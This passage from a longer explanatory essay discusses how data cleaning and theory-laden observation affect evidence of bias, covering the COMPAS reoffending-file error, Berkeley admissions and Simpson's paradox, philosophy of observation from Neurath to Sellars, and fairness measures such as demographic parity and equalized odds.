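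If two defendants were assessed on the same day in October 2014, and one was arrested again in November while the other was not arrested again, ProPublica's rule included the first in the file and left out the second. Everyone in the file who was assessed in the last nine months of 2014 was therefore a reoffender. These 998 people were added to the 2,473 reoffenders who belonged there, so the file had 40% too many reoffenders. The file was already perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness when Barenstein found the error. Barenstein plotted defendants by assessment date and saw that those who hadn't reoffended suddenly disappeared from the file in April 2014.

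The error left the false positive rates unchanged, because ProPublica had correctly handled the people who did not reoffend. But the share of flags that are correct, which was Northpointe's measure, depends on the proportion of people in the file who reoffended. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't. Then 62% of its flags are correct at the 45.1% reoffending rate in ProPublica's file, but only 53% are correct at Barenstein's corrected rate of 36.2%.

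Recognising this as a mistake requires no value judgement. ProPublica could have chosen a one-year or three-year window, but once it chose two years, it had to treat reoffenders and others alike. It still had a little discretion over the cut-off. An even earlier one might be justified because people can't easily commit new offences on the street while they are in jail, but Barenstein found that using one made little difference to his results.

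### How choices about cleaning affect fairness scores

Researchers who use the same dataset often prepare it differently. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 publications. Of the publications that used the COMPAS data, 59 gave enough information to show how they treated race, and they treated it in eight different ways. Thirty-eight discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and only one used all six original categories. That publication was also the only one to keep Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

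For half of the 262 prediction experiments, the publication either didn't identify the information used to make the predictions or left readers to guess it. Another popular dataset describes credit applicants in Germany. Ten of the 22 publications that used it reported extracting people's sex from a column that doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

To see whether such choices matter, Simson and colleagues used records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. The task was to predict which customers would open a fixed-term savings account. Across nine publications, researchers had prepared these records in seven ways. They used different versions of the file, compared customers by age, job or marital status, and split ages into two groups at different points. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven prepared datasets and ranked them, first by predictive performance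 and then by how much their error rates differed between groups.

They then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation between versions was 0.747 for performance but 0.04 for fairness. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another.

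This result is striking, but some of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups of customers, not from cleaning the data differently. A model that treats old and young customers alike may still treat married and single ones differently. The models also differed less in fairness than in performance, so small chance differences could have reordered the fairness ranking more easily. On average, the best and worst models were 0.10 apart on the fairness measure and 0.20 apart on the performance measure (both run from 0 to 1). The result is a good reason not to choose the "fairest" model based on one prepared dataset, but it doesn't show how much of the instability comes from cleaning alone.

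*Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, by Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, used five research datasets to study whether the records flagged by common error-detection methods tend to belong to people of a particular sex, race or age. It also examined how automated cleaning affects predictions, and found that it can make them less fair. The order of cleaning and fairness adjustments can matter too. An experiment in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) added duplicates and deliberately misleading records to standard datasets. On one of them, cleaning the data first gave more equal predictions for men and women than adjusting for fairness first, presumably because deleting records later can undo some of the adjustment. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey of the field, still lists the effect of cleaning on fairness as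 an open research question.

An analyst who doesn't know which choice is right can try every defensible combination and publish the full range of results, which statisticians call a *multiverse analysis*. For the job applicants, this would mean reporting that the gap is 0 if the incomplete records resemble the complete ones and 20 points if none of the applicants with incomplete records is qualified. Reporting the range is more honest than picking one figure, but the range depends on which choices the analyst considers defensible. ProPublica's rule should be excluded because it was wrong. If the range is wide, it may be better to contact 40 people for the missing information than to report the midpoint.

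### Known faults and judgement calls

Some cleaning hardly seems to be a choice. If a sensor always reads two degrees too high, anyone who wants the temperature should subtract two. The correction does require a belief that the sensor is faulty, and that belief depends on theory, as a defender of the interpretation thesis can point out. But people can test the belief, for instance by putting the sensor in melting ice. The correction is then about as well supported as any other measurement.

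Such cases differ from Millikan's because the evidence of a fault doesn't depend on the result. Katz knew that footsteps shook his equipment, and the South Pole scientists could check which channels someone had read. As far as his notebook shows, Millikan had no evidence of a fault except a charge that he didn't like. One safeguard is to write the rule for correcting or discarding readings before seeing how it affects the conclusion, and then apply it to every reading, including the ones that look right.

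Many cases fall in between. If an applicant reports earning $4 million a year, the figure may be a typing error, or the applicant may be rich. There is a right answer, and a phone call might settle it, but an analyst with a million records can't call every applicant. A rule that deletes all incomes above $1 million will remove some errors and some accurate figures. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose. The rule might do little harm to an estimate of the typical income, but it would badly distort a study of inequality.

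When researchers drop Asian and Native American defendants from the COMPAS data, they aren't correcting a fault. Simson and colleagues suspect that they do it partly because many methods are easier to use with two groups, and partly because estimates for small groups are unstable. Unstable estimates are a real problem, but researchers could keep the groups and report how uncertain the estimates are. Results that leave these groups out may still be right for black and white defendants, but they can't support a claim that the tool is fair to everyone.

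### Undoing and redoing the processing

Even a sensible-looking rule can turn out to be wrong, so it matters whether someone can undo it later. Undoing it requires *provenance*, the documented history of how people collected, classified and processed the data. In *Evidence Enriched*, Boyd proposes that scientists treat this history as part of the evidence. On her view, the evidence consists of every result from the first record to the final figure, and notes on how people produced each one.

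For a volcanic rock, the notes on collection would include who picked it up, where and when, and what the weather was like. The notes on processing would include the instrument used to date the rock, the correction for contamination by air, and the formula for converting isotope amounts into an age. If a later scientist rejects one of the assumptions, she can reprocess the data from the last result that doesn't depend on it. NASA's team did something similar with the ozone readings, and Barenstein could correct ProPublica's file because ProPublica had published its data.

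Boyd thinks this also explains how science can accumulate evidence when results conflict. Edwin Hubble estimated that the universe was expanding at about 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while data from the Planck satellite give about 68. Boyd holds that each result should come with the assumptions behind it. The two rates contradict each other when stated alone, but a rate of 500 under one set of assumptions is consistent with a rate of 68 under another.

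The same is true of the three gaps between the job applicants. But this makes consistency rather easy to achieve. Someone deciding whether an employer has treated group B unfairly needs to know which assumption is true, and the notes can only help her decide what to check.

Boyd accepts that some evidence can't be saved, because nobody can go back further than the first record. One of her examples is an experiment that eventually detected weak neutral currents. Its designers originally planned to record only events that produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Neutral-current events don't produce muons, so the experiment would have missed them all. With good notes, later physicists would have known not to treat the absence of neutral currents from the records as evidence against them, but they couldn't have recovered the events by reprocessing the data.

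Outside science, the notes are often missing. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich say that the database systems companies use typically have no strong way of tracking where a piece of data goes. This makes it hard to comply with European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased, because a company can't erase data thoroughly without knowing which other results it derived from that data. Once the company has erased a person's data, though, nobody can repeat the original analysis with that person included.

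An employer that has kept the 40 incomplete applications can still contact the people who sent them. If it has deleted those applications without noting what it deleted, it will find that half of each group is qualified and have no reason to look further.

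## The view that facts can speak for themselves

Whether the 40 applicants with incomplete records are qualified doesn't depend on what the employer hopes is true. People who think that facts can speak for themselves have cases like this in mind, but they draw different conclusions from them. They include strong and moderate empiricists, as well as the logical empiricists, who looked for observations that everyone could accept, whatever their theories or politics.

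### Neutral reports as common ground

The logical empiricists were a group of philosophers and scientists, many of them in Vienna, most active in the 1920s and 1930s. They wanted to explain why physics deserves more trust than astrology or political propaganda. This was urgent because Nazis were claiming that Jews and "Aryans" think in fundamentally different ways, and that German students therefore shouldn't have to learn physics suited to Einstein. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical empiricists replied that people should judge theories by observation, because nobody's culture or ethnicity affects what an observation supports.

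This reply works only if people can check the observation without already accepting the theory. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight about twice as much as a Newtonian calculation suggested. Someone can measure the positions of stars on eclipse photographs without first accepting either theory.

The logical empiricists disagreed about what an observation report should describe. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Protocol Sentences*, Moritz Schlick thought that only statements about one's own immediate experience are beyond doubt. On this view, a chemist may be wrong that a liquid is acidic, but not that it looks red to her now. However, nobody else can check how it looks to her. Carl Hempel preferred reports of public facts, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial. Other people can check such reports, but the reports may be wrong if someone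 reads the dial from an angle.

Otto Neurath, another member of the group, also wanted common ground, but he gave up on certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* describes his work in Vienna's socialist politics from 1921 to 1934, especially in housing and adult education. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), he denied that science could start from conclusively established observation reports, which he called protocols. "We are like sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea," he wrote, and they can never take it apart in dry dock.

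One of Neurath's sample protocols records that Otto said to himself at 3:16 that he had seen a table in the room at 3:15. The name and times make clear that the report is a claim about a person, who might have been dreaming. *Neurath's protocol statements revisited* reads the proposal as an early theory of scientific testimony. Neurath thought that when a protocol conflicts with what scientists already accept, they can either revise what they accept or throw out the protocol.

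Schlick objected that this would let people protect any story, even a fairy tale, by discarding every report that contradicted it. Neurath's rule does seem to allow that, because it doesn't determine which belief to give up. Chadwick's blind test gave Pettersson's and Rutherford's laboratories a better reason to reject the flashes that Pettersson's assistants reported. But the test relied on other observations that someone could also question, so the example still fits Neurath's picture of the ship.

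In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that knowledge has a starting point that needs no support, which he called the *myth of the given*. The given was supposed to be something people know just by having an experience, without knowing anything else, and that can support the rest of what they know about the world. Sellars argued, roughly, that nothing can meet both conditions. A bare sensation of green requires no other knowledge, but it isn't a claim, so it can't be a reason to believe one. The judgement that a tie is green can be a reason, but making it requires other knowledge.

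Wilfrid Sellars gives the example of John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John says a tie is green, and a friend takes him outside, where he sees that it is blue. After this happens a few times, John learns to say under the lamps only that a tie "looks green". He could learn to make this claim, which sounds safer and more basic, only because he already knew something about colours and the conditions for judging them.

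Sellars accepted that John, standing outside, simply sees that the tie is blue, without inferring it from anything else. He denied only that anyone can have such knowledge without knowing other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* describes Sellars's theory of knowledge as coherentist, which means that beliefs support one another instead of resting on a foundation.

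Neurath and Sellars were right that no report justifies itself, but two sides of a dispute can still have common ground if both have reason to accept the same reports. A bigger practical difficulty is that people without the right training often can't judge scientific results for themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone who has never measured a photographic plate has to trust people who have, and propagandists can attack that trust without disputing any observations.

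### Enough data to do without theory

The strong empiricist Chris Anderson (2008) was more interested in prediction than in certainty. In his *Wired* essay, he argued that scientists had put up with simplified models because they had nothing better. Google, by contrast, ranked web pages by counting links, without knowing why one page was better than another, and translated languages without "knowing" them. The geneticist Craig Venter had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of unknown species, but couldn't say what they looked like or how they lived. Anderson concluded that "correlation is enough" and that the cycle of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete.

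Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier defended a similar view in a 2013 book. According to *Big Data and the Little Big Bang*, they argued that researchers who have all the data ("n = all") no longer need samples and can worry less about exactness. They also thought that knowing which things occur together is often more useful than knowing why.

There is a good argument for this view. A researcher with 200 survey responses needs a theory to choose which patterns to test, because if she tries hundreds, some will fit by chance. With 200 million records, a computer can try many patterns and then check the best ones on records it hasn't used. Someone who only wants to predict which link people will click may never need to know why they click it.

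But Anderson's own examples depend on theory. Counting links is a good way to rank pages only if people tend to link to pages they find useful. Venter inferred a new species from a DNA sequence unlike any other in the database, which assumes a limit on how much DNA can vary within a species. If that assumption were wrong, his count of species would be wrong too, however much DNA he sequenced.

More data also reduces only some kinds of error. Taking 500 readings of lead's melting point instead of five, with the same spread, would lower the standard error from 0.13°C to 0.013°C, but a faulty sensor would make the average wrong by just as much.

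A complete set of records can also miss many cases. Oakland's police files could contain every drug crime that officers recorded and still miss most of the drug crime in the city. Google had a related problem when it used searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. It had a huge number of searches, but people who search for flu symptoms don't always have flu. David Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

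*The End of Theory?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replied to Anderson within days. It accepts that enough data can rule out coincidence, but points out that a correlation can be real without showing what causes what. If people who eat spinach have stronger muscles, spinach may build muscle. Or people in poor health may have weak muscles and also dislike spinach, perhaps because it is bad for them, in which case telling everyone to eat more of it would do harm. Anderson could answer that a company can use the correlation to guess who is strong, whatever the cause. But a doctor who wants to make people stronger needs to know the cause, and finding it takes an experiment or assumptions about how else spinach eaters differ from other people.

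### Why learning requires a bias

There is a more basic reason why we can't draw conclusions from data alone. Suppose a bank records whether each borrower has a job, owns a home and has borrowed before. These three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, and the bank has seen five of them. For simplicity, assume that people with the same combination always do the same thing.

| Job | Home | Borrowed before | Outcome | Prediction from "has a job" | Prediction from "has a job and at least one of the others" |
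|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Repaid | Repay | Repay |
| Yes | Yes | No | Repaid | Repay | Repay |
| Yes | No | Yes | Repaid | Repay | Repay |
| No | Yes | Yes | Defaulted | Default | Default |
| No | No | No | Defaulted | Default | Default |
| Yes | No | No | Not seen | Repay | Default |
| No | Yes | No | Not seen | Default | Default |
| No | No | Yes | Not seen | Default | Default |

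Both rules fit everything the bank has seen, but they disagree about someone who has a job, rents and has never borrowed. A rule could predict either outcome for each of the three unseen combinations, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit the data equally well. A million more borrowers with the same five combinations would not eliminate any of these rules.

The bank could wait until it has seen all eight combinations, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations, so even a bank with 10 million customers would have seen less than 1% of them.

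A computer that learns from the bank's records therefore needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads it to prefer one rule over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" here doesn't mean unfairness. Preferring short rules is an inductive bias, and so is preferring to treat similar people similarly. The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science show that, averaged over every possible rule, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. In the bank's case, any set of predictions for the three unseen combinations gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight rules.

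Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, uses these theorems to argue against what Andrews calls the *theory-free ideal*, the belief that science should minimize or eliminate the influence of theory. Andrews traces the ideal to Francis Bacon in the seventeenth century, and also finds it in Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who claimed to study heredity without theory while promoting eugenics. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* notes that people rarely argue for the ideal openly, and that it shows mainly in how scientists describe their methods.

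Andrews admits that the theorems apply to a very artificial setting, because they treat every possible rule equally, but thinks the lesson holds in practice. The philosopher John Norton, whom Andrews cites, reached a similar conclusion without drawing on computer science. A few samples are enough to show that the element bismuth melts at 271°C, because pure samples of an element generally have the same melting point. A few samples of wax would not be enough to show that all wax melts at one temperature, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, but a fact about chemistry justifies the first.

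### What the success of machine learning changes

Machine learning, in which computers find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, has advanced much further since 2008 than its critics expected. Computers now translate well after training on huge amounts of text, without linguists writing out the grammar of each language. Anderson was right that engineers could drop many of the specific theories they once relied on.

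Andrews's main example of success is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Andrews thinks it depended on biological theory at every stage. The designers built the network around comparing a protein with related proteins from other species. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds. The designers also trained the network with scoring rules that penalised shapes with impossible chemical bonds.

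Andrews's example of a failure is research on gene activity in single cells. The datasets can have hundreds of thousands of variables, so biologists often compress them into a two-dimensional picture and look for clusters of similar cells. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter showed in 2021 that the standard methods badly distort the distances between cells. They forced the same data into the shapes of a flower and an elephant, and found that these pictures preserved the important relationships at least as well as the standard ones did. Biologists who trust the standard pictures may be finding clusters that the methods created.

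One success and one failure can't show that theory made the difference, and AlphaFold only partly supports Andrews's argument. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, dropped the penalties for impossible bonds and still predicted structures well. Andrews also defines theory broadly enough to include any knowledge or concept of the thing under study. On that definition, no research is free of theory, but Anderson could accept this and still say that scientists need far fewer detailed hypotheses than before.

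That weaker claim has turned out to be largely true. AlphaFold 2 is based on the transformer, a type of neural network also used for translation and many other tasks. A learner always needs an inductive bias, but a fairly general one can work in very different subjects if the world is regular enough. Engineers can also test a bias by checking predictions on records they kept out of training.

Such a test shows how well a system predicts records like the ones it learned from. A program could predict pulse oximeter readings almost perfectly, for dark-skinned and light-skinned patients alike, and still miss low blood oxygen in the same patients the oximeter does. The error would show up only if someone compared the predictions with arterial blood tests.

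### Letting a reliable instrument decide

Moderate empiricism is easier to defend because it allows theory to influence the choice of question, instrument and inductive bias. It requires only that an instrument's readings would probably have been different if the thing it measures had been different.

Chadwick tested whether the flashes that Pettersson's assistants reported depended on particles hitting the screen. Watching the screen himself would only have set one laboratory's observations against the other's, so he secretly blocked the particles, which left the assistants' expectations unchanged. They were about as likely to report a flash whether or not the particles were blocked (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so a reported flash gave almost no reason to think that a particle had hit the screen.

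An instrument that passes such a test can serve people who disagree about theory. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed on the water levels in their test of gases, and they gave similar figures for how long a mouse could live, or a candle burn, in a closed jar. Such agreement gives the logical empiricists much of what they wanted without requiring a special language for observation.

Scientists can even find evidence against a theory they used to design the experiment. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's movement through the aether, the substance physicists then thought carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles, and brought them back together to make a pattern of light and dark bands. According to the aether theory, turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by about 0.4 of the width of a band, but the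 shift they measured was less than a twentieth of that.

The philosopher Ronald Laymon, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this case to show that assuming a theory while testing it can be harmless. Physicists' assumptions didn't determine whether the bands moved, but they still had to work out what the result meant for the aether. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the aether by proposing that objects moving through it contract just enough to cancel the shift.

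Woodward similarly argues that Millikan could have found that charge doesn't come in equal units. If three drops had carried charges of 3.2, 4.1 and 5.7 in the same units, no basic charge close to 1.6 would have fitted them all. This defence works only if Millikan would have kept such drops, and he did leave out at least one that didn't fit. Franklin later found that the drops Millikan left out made little difference to his value, but nobody could have known that without the notebooks.

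The weak point of moderate empiricism is the word "reliable". Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, borrow an example from Franklin. Someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated is reasoning in a circle, because the thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. They can avoid this by checking the mercury thermometer against one that works differently, such as one that measures electrical resistance.

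Police records of drug crime can't be checked as reliably as one thermometer can be checked against another. A moderate empiricist shouldn't conclude that the records are wrong, but isn't justified in assuming that they show where the crime occurred.

### Whether the evidence of bias is biased too

People usually find bias in one dataset by using another. Sjoding and his colleagues relied on blood tests, Lum and Isaac on a national survey, and ProPublica on arrest records. If every dataset contains interpretation, then the datasets used to find bias contain it too.

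Critics object that defenders of the interpretation thesis rely on interpreted data for their own evidence of bias. They argue that if interpretation makes data untrustworthy, defenders have no reason to trust that evidence, and if it doesn't, defenders can't object to a dataset just because it contains interpretation.

Feminist philosophers of science have discussed a version of this problem for decades. Louise Antony called it the *bias paradox* in 1993. Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, asks how someone can criticise gender bias as harmful to knowledge while holding that all scientific knowledge is partial and depends on the social position of the people who produce it. *The bias paradox* describes the underlying worry that if people give up impartiality even as an ideal, they seem to have no principled way to judge between perspectives.

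The objection succeeds against anyone who dismisses a dataset only because people made it. But the interpretation thesis doesn't imply that interpreted data are untrustworthy, so its defenders can accept that interpretation alone is no reason to reject a dataset. They then have to explain how to tell harmful interpretation from harmless interpretation.

In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, Elizabeth Anderson (2004) proposes asking whether people's values drive their research to a predetermined conclusion. She thinks some of what people call bias is harmless. Genetic research on cancer reveals little about diet, for example, but every study leaves something out. A study may also be better at finding evidence for one side of a controversy, which makes it less useful for settling the matter but doesn't make its findings false. She rules out designs that leave no fair chance of finding evidence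 against the researchers' hypothesis.

Anderson's example is research on divorce. Judith Wallerstein, a clinical psychologist, thought of divorce mainly as a loss. Critics objected that she had studied a clinical sample, which would contain too many people who were coping badly. Anderson blames the sample, not the negative view of divorce. Abigail Stewart and her colleagues, who brought feminist values to the subject, found families through court records instead. The researchers were unhappy to find that some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by their fathers. When they looked further, they found that the harm came from visits in families where the parents were still fighting.

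Stewart's team then decided to examine welcome results as closely as unwelcome ones. They had found that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. When they looked again, they found that this was true of mothers who had worked before the divorce, but mothers who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job afterwards.

Treating welcome and unwelcome results alike stops researchers from looking harder only when it suits them, but chance can still mislead them. If a team tests 20 independent patterns, none of them real, and each has a 5% chance of appearing by chance, the probability that at least one appears is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers therefore need to check any pattern they find on a second look in new families.

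Much of the evidence of bias in the earlier examples passes Anderson's test because it could have turned out otherwise. The survey that Lum and Isaac used could have shown drug use concentrated where the police made arrests. ProPublica could have found equal false positive rates for black and white defendants. Checking pulse oximeters only against their own readings would fail the test, because it could not reveal an error. The test can therefore count against evidence of fairness as well as evidence of bias.

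Someone still has to judge whether a study had a fair chance of going the other way, and people are poor judges of their own assumptions. The philosopher Helen Longino therefore relies on the scientific community to check them. As Rolin explains, Longino thinks scientific knowledge is more objective the better the community meets four conditions: it has public places for criticism, its members change their views in response, they share standards that include fitting the evidence, and they have equal intellectual authority except where they differ in expertise. Researchers are more likely to notice an assumption that clashes with their own values, so a community with varied values should catch more mistakes.

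Barenstein's correction of ProPublica's file is a small example of such criticism. But critics whom Rolin discusses point out that real communities often fall short of Longino's conditions, which leaves their researchers with little guidance. Some also worry that racists and sexists could demand a hearing by claiming to add diversity. Longino could reply that members have to respond to criticism as well as make it, so a view that keeps failing against the evidence loses its claim to attention. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, argues that diversity isn't enough unless institutions also ensure that people get a fair hearing.

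### Five ways to check a theory-laden result

Doboszewski and Elder look at cases where researchers have to rely on theory. LIGO and Virgo detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that two black holes produce when they collide. To estimate the black holes' masses, physicists compare the signal with simulations based on Einstein's general relativity. If they then use those estimates as evidence for general relativity, they are assuming the theory they want to test.

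Doboszewski and Elder think relying on theory is a problem when it rules out a contrary result or makes one very unlikely. They think it may also be a problem when nobody has an independent check. They describe five strategies for reducing the risk.

| Strategy | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Measure the same thing in another way | Estimating the mass of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from the motion of stars and gas as well as from its image |
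| Weakening | Vary the assumptions and widen the margin of error to cover the results | Blurring several versions of the M87 image to match the least sharp one |
| Explicit comparison | Work out what a particular rival theory predicts | Comparing the image with what a wormhole would look like |
| Generic effect | Look for a sign that many rival theories share | Searching for "echoes" in the waves, which would suggest that the object has a surface |
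| Parameterisation | Add adjustable numbers to the theory and see which values fit best | Letting the waves depart slightly from Einstein's predictions |

Independent evidence doesn't always agree. Before astronomers had an image of M87's black hole, they estimated its mass from the motion of stars and from the motion of gas, and the estimate from stars was nearly twice as large. The image supported the larger estimate.

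For a single collision between black holes, only the last three strategies are available. Nobody can observe the collision in another way, and a margin of error wide enough to cover every theory would make the estimate useless. But physicists can still get results that count against general relativity. Searches for echoes could have found some, but haven't so far. Physicists can also estimate the masses separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal, and a disagreement would suggest a problem with the theory.

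These checks can't rule out every alternative. Explicit comparison works only for theories somebody has worked out. Parameterisation covers some theories nobody has thought of yet, but it assumes Einstein's predictions are roughly right.

The same strategies can help with ordinary records. A critic who worries that the national survey missed a concentration of drug users in Oakland can weaken Lum and Isaac's conclusion to allow for it. Suppose drug use in the two heavily policed areas was ten times as high as elsewhere, instead of about the same per resident. Those areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests, so the gap in arrests would still be around 20 times as large as the gap in drug use.

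## How one table can support opposite findings of discrimination

Unlike the gap in drug arrests in Oakland, some gaps appear or disappear depending on how someone groups the records, even if every record is correct.

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and about 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues investigated whether the university had discriminated against women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the overall gap was too large to be due to chance, but that admission rates did not differ significantly between men and women who had applied to the same department.

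The six largest departments show how this can happen. The counts come from the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
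| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Women did better than men in four departments and slightly worse in C and E. But more than half of the men, and only 7% of the women, applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A rejected woman could cite the bottom row as evidence of discrimination, and the university could cite the other six rows in its defence.

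A single figure for how the departments treated women depends on how much each department counts. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each department by its total number of applicants, which gives an admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women. Judea Pearl imagines the women applying to the same departments but writing "male" on the form. If the departments had then admitted them at the men's rates, 555 women would have got in rather than 557. Weighting by where the men applied instead gives women an advantage of seven percentage points. All three results come from the same table, and any of them could hide one department that favours men and another that favours women.

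### Why the right comparison depends on causes

Bickel and his colleagues compared applicants within departments because each department made its own decisions and people chose where to apply. If applicants had instead applied to Berkeley as a whole, and a central office had sent most of the women to the crowded departments, the table could have been the same. The office's allocation would then have been part of how the university treated women, and comparing applicants within departments would have hidden it.

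Even if applicants chose their departments freely, comparing men and women within departments can mislead. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that a factor missing from the data, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Technical skill could also affect both. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to an engineering department, but most women with weaker preparation have chosen not to apply.

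| | Well prepared | Less well prepared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men admitted | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 44 of 100 |
| Women admitted | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 44 of 100 |

The department admits 44% of each sex, but it turns away half of the well-prepared women and only a fifth of the well-prepared men. The opposite error is also possible, since a department with unequal admission rates could be treating equally qualified people alike.

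Bhadane and his co-authors tested whether the Berkeley figures are compatible with sex having no direct effect on admission, if hidden causes like these are allowed. For each department, they took the share of all male applicants who applied there and got in, took the same share for women, and kept the larger. They did the same for applicants rejected there, then added the two numbers. If the sum is above 1 for any department, sex must have had a direct effect, given their other assumptions. The highest sum is 0.32, for department C. They conclude that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from the available data.

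That is correct, but the test could not have found discrimination in these six departments no matter whom they admitted. If department C had admitted all 325 of its male applicants and rejected all 593 women, the sum would have been only 0.44. The test allows for the possibility that all the men who chose department C were well qualified and none of the women were. Ruling that out would require records of the applicants' qualifications, or at least an assumption about how much they could have differed.

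The same problem arises with police stops. *Evidence for Police Discrimination* points out that police could stop minority and other residents at the same rate across a city while stopping minority residents more often in every district. For example, police might stop 15% of minority residents and 10% of others in one district, and 5% and 2% in another. If 10% of minority residents and half of the others live in the first district, police stop 6% of each group overall. Comparing people within districts makes sense if the suspicion is about the officers on patrol, but not if it is about the commanders who decide where to send patrols, because those decisions affect how stop rates differ between districts.

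### Constructs, records and decisions

The Berkeley table recorded the decisions correctly but left out the applicants' qualifications, so nobody could use it to compare equally qualified men and women. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes this kind of gap in general terms by distinguishing three "spaces", each a set of people or outcomes with a measure of how similar any two members are.

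The *construct space* describes people as they really are in the respects that should matter for a decision. A college might care about perseverance, for example. The *observed space* describes them as they appear in the records, perhaps through answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The *decision space* contains the possible outcomes, such as admission and rejection. Ideally, the college would base its decisions on the construct space, but it has access only to the observed space.

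Friedler and her co-authors call a decision rule fair if it gives similar outcomes to people who are similar in the construct space. Nobody can check this directly, so the college has to make an assumption about the construct, and the paper describes two common ones.

The first is *what you see is what you get*. It holds that the records match reality closely, so the recorded difference between any two people is within a small margin of the true difference. A college that makes this assumption can treat similar people similarly by treating similar records similarly. (Even then, a yes-or-no decision will separate some pairs of nearly identical applicants, because one is just above the cut-off and the other just below.)

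The second, *we're all equal*, holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, although individuals within each group may differ a lot. On this view, any difference between the groups in the records must come from the recording process. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students, so the same score may not indicate the same ability.

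One assumption is about how records relate to the construct, and the other is about the construct alone. They can both be true, if the groups are alike and the records show it, or both be false, if the groups differ but the records exaggerate the difference.

### Which fairness measures suit each assumption

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use these assumptions to explain why people choose different fairness measures. They start from a kind of discrimination they call *disparity amplification*, in which the gap between two groups' rates of being flagged is larger than the gap in the construct. They say an assumption supports a measure if it implies both that every model that passes the measure avoids disparity amplification and that a perfectly accurate model passes.

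*Demographic parity* requires a system to flag the same share of each group. This suits the assumption that the groups are alike, because a perfect model would then flag them equally often. If the groups differ, any model that satisfies demographic parity must make mistakes. Yeom and Tschantz prove that its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, is at most 1 minus half the gap between the groups' true rates. For a gap of 10 percentage points, that limit is 95%.

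*Equalized odds* requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, which is close to what ProPublica looked for in its analysis of COMPAS. It suits the assumption that records match reality. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two groups' base rates, t for the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and f for the false positive rate. The model flags a share tp + f(1 − p) of each group, so the gap in flags is

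(t − f) × (p₁ − p₂).

Since t − f can't be more than 1, the gap in flags can't be larger than the gap in base rates. If the model flags 60% of people who reoffend and 30% of those who don't, base rates of 50% and 40% lead to a three-point gap in flags. But p₁ and p₂ are base rates in the records. If the records exaggerate the true gap in reoffending, a model can satisfy equalized odds on those records and still produce a gap in flags larger than the true one.

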